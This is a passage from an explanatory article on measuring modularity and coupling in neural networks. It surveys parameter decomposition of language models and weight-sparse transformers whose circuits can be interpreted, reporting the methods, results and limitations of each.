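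But a clean graph may be a product of the method. The same paper proves that in a network without activation functions, the basis always connects each direction to at most one direction in the next layer, so every such network looks perfectly divided. If the two inputs in the rotation example have equal variance but tend to rise and fall together, one path carries their sum and the other their difference. Each output then depends on both paths, even though the network computes the outputs from separate inputs. The proof does not apply to real networks, which have activation functions, but it is a reason to test the modules by other means.

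Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of network, using principal components alone as the baseline. The first were five small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so ideally each frequency would have its own module. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in one network, but the researchers chose it as their clearest case and adjusted the clustering algorithm for it. Results for the other four were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the search for modules was unreliable. They also counted how many edges the networks needed to keep 99.9% accuracy. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next layer in only three.

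The method worked better on networks with two layers of 60 neurons that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. It always needed fewer edges than principal components, and 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers used the true label to correct this direction for each image, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they understood its role. These networks are weak, however, since a linear classifier on the pixels gets about 41%.

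The method helped little on GPT-2 small. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered fairly large. The new basis did slightly better in some layers, but its directions were no easier to interpret, and the graphs showed no evidence of modules. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method fails because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, which would be false under superposition. They computed *Q* on these graphs but did not test whether removing a module would damage one ability and spare the others.

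### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition drops this assumption by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each the same size as the network. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights and to be simple, which here means that their matrices have low rank. It also pushes for only a few components to be needed to reproduce the output for any one input.

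The pentagon network, which compresses five features into two numbers, shows why this helps. Its matrix *W* has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. The natural component for a feature is a copy of *W* with the other four columns set to zero. The five components add up to *W*, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. Ablating a feature's direction weakened the other four features, but ablating its component leaves them intact because their columns stay the same. The five functions are therefore separable, although they share both hidden neurons.

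Braun and colleagues recovered one component per feature in this type of network, with a small error. They also recovered the known parts of two other networks, one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers. But the method needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. It also requires choosing in advance how many components are active on average.

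Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved both problems by splitting each weight matrix into smaller pieces:

*W* ≈ Σ *u*_c *v*_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, is a matrix of rank one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, describes *v*_c as the direction the piece reads from and *u*_c as the direction it writes to. A weight matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

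For each input, a separately trained function gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes every *g* towards 0. Removing all or part of a piece with a *g* of 0, alone or together with any other unimportant pieces, must therefore leave the output unchanged. The method recovered the known parts of all the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones.

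Pieces that an input doesn't need must not affect the result, which is a strict form of low coupling. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does, so both count as important.

The pieces also carry over to a new basis. If the activations between two linear layers are rotated and the weights adjusted to match, each piece becomes another rank-one matrix with the same effect on the output. Its importance can stay the same, and so can the product *v*·*u*, which measures how strongly a piece in the second layer responds to the output of a piece in the first.

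### A language model in ten thousand pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The new version removes unimportant pieces at random, and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the limit of parameter decomposition so far at about 100 million weights.

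The decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) were important at each position in a text. Running the model with only the important pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. The pieces are not fully independent. When a search looked for harmful removals among the supposedly unimportant pieces, the divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, where 0 means identical. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since harmful combinations are rare, but they expect that better decompositions are possible.

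A piece may also combine unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons. The circuits form eight groups, and the circuits in each group start from or lead to the same neurons. The eight matrices for a group add up to a matrix of rank one, so the original method could report eight pieces for 64 functions. In the 1974 terminology, each piece would have only coincidental cohesion. The new version therefore penalizes pieces that are important very often, so that one piece active on half the inputs receives a larger penalty than two pieces active on a quarter each. Even so, some pieces in the language model seemed to have two unrelated roles.

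The paper contains something close to a coupling measure for attention layers, where a token's query determines which earlier tokens' keys it attends to. The interaction strength of a query piece and a key piece is how closely their outputs match at a given distance in the text. In the second layer, one pair interacted most strongly at short distances. The researchers ablated query pieces one at a time, and only ablating the one from this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

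The measure therefore agreed with an ablation result, but size could explain the agreement. The two pieces in the pair also had the largest weights of their kind in the layer, and both were important at more than 96% of positions. A researcher who ablated the largest query piece would have found the same effect. Testing whether interaction strength adds information would require comparing pieces of similar size and activity.

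The nearest thing to cohesion is a clustering method that groups pieces that are important at the same positions. It minimizes the length of a description of which groups are active and what they contain. For two pieces that are important equally often, merging them shortens the description if

*α* < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (log₂ *k*) / 2

where *p* is the share of one piece's active positions at which the other is also active, *k* is the number of groups, and *α* sets the cost of large groups. With 10,000 groups, an *α* of 1 merges two pieces whose activity overlaps by more than 13%, while an *α* of 10 requires more than 60%. The modules therefore depend heavily on *α*, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They found single pieces interpretable enough that they rarely used the clusters.

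Any coupling score based on these pieces may also change from one run to the next. When the researchers decomposed the same model again from different random starting points, the average similarity between a piece and its best match in another run was 0.28, where 1 means identical. Before training, it was 0.01. The number of pieces in use, by a different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when they varied the number available from half to four times the original. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, in which case a coupling score would describe one decomposition rather than the network.

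They also tested whether the effects of changing one piece stay contained, which is one of the outcomes a coupling metric should predict. They chose a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would complete them with an "o", making a surprised face. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, and penalized side effects. With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit on nearby text but a worse one on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both.

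The edit worked without any training, but its effects were no better contained than those of a conventional edit with enough data. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this example because the model seemed to have a few pieces that dealt only with emoticons, and they call the example cherry-picked. A single edit also can't show whether pieces that interact more weakly are safer to change.

### Networks with most weights at zero

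All these methods start from an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained language models to have sparse connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. Ablating a circuit severely harmed the model's performance on that circuit's task.

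The quotation mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records which kind they are. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

Coupling here is simply the number of connections between a circuit's parts and the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues counted these for three circuits they had interpreted by hand. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

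| Task | Main parts of the circuit | Connections to the rest of the model | Connections per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Track whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 | 14 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 connections and most of them serve other purposes, so even a very small circuit in a very sparse model is far from isolated. The count for the list circuit leaves out 59 less important parts with another 1,217 connections.

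Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could discover the string circuit just by following its connections, without examples of the task, and less optimistic about the other two circuits. This is a sensible use of a coupling measure, but they judged only three circuits from two models, and nobody tried tracing them this way. They also tested whether each circuit was necessary for its own task, but did not report whether ablating circuits with fewer outside connections did less harm to other tasks.

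They did confirm one of their explanations by using it to make a prediction. The list circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model failed on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The number of connections depends partly on the basis. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change it, because a weight of zero stays zero, but a rotation can. In the rotation example, the number doubles from four to eight. If a model is limited to a few nonzero weights, however, training favors a basis with few connections over a rotated version with more. The count still doesn't measure how much each connection matters.

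Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser worsened predictions, but enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Some concepts also remained spread over several nodes that had other uses. Still, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

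Sparse models might still help researchers understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a frozen ordinary model, with maps that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar change for another task had a weaker effect. With such a pair of models, researchers could measure coupling in the sparse model and test directly whether it predicts the side effects of changes in the ordinary one.
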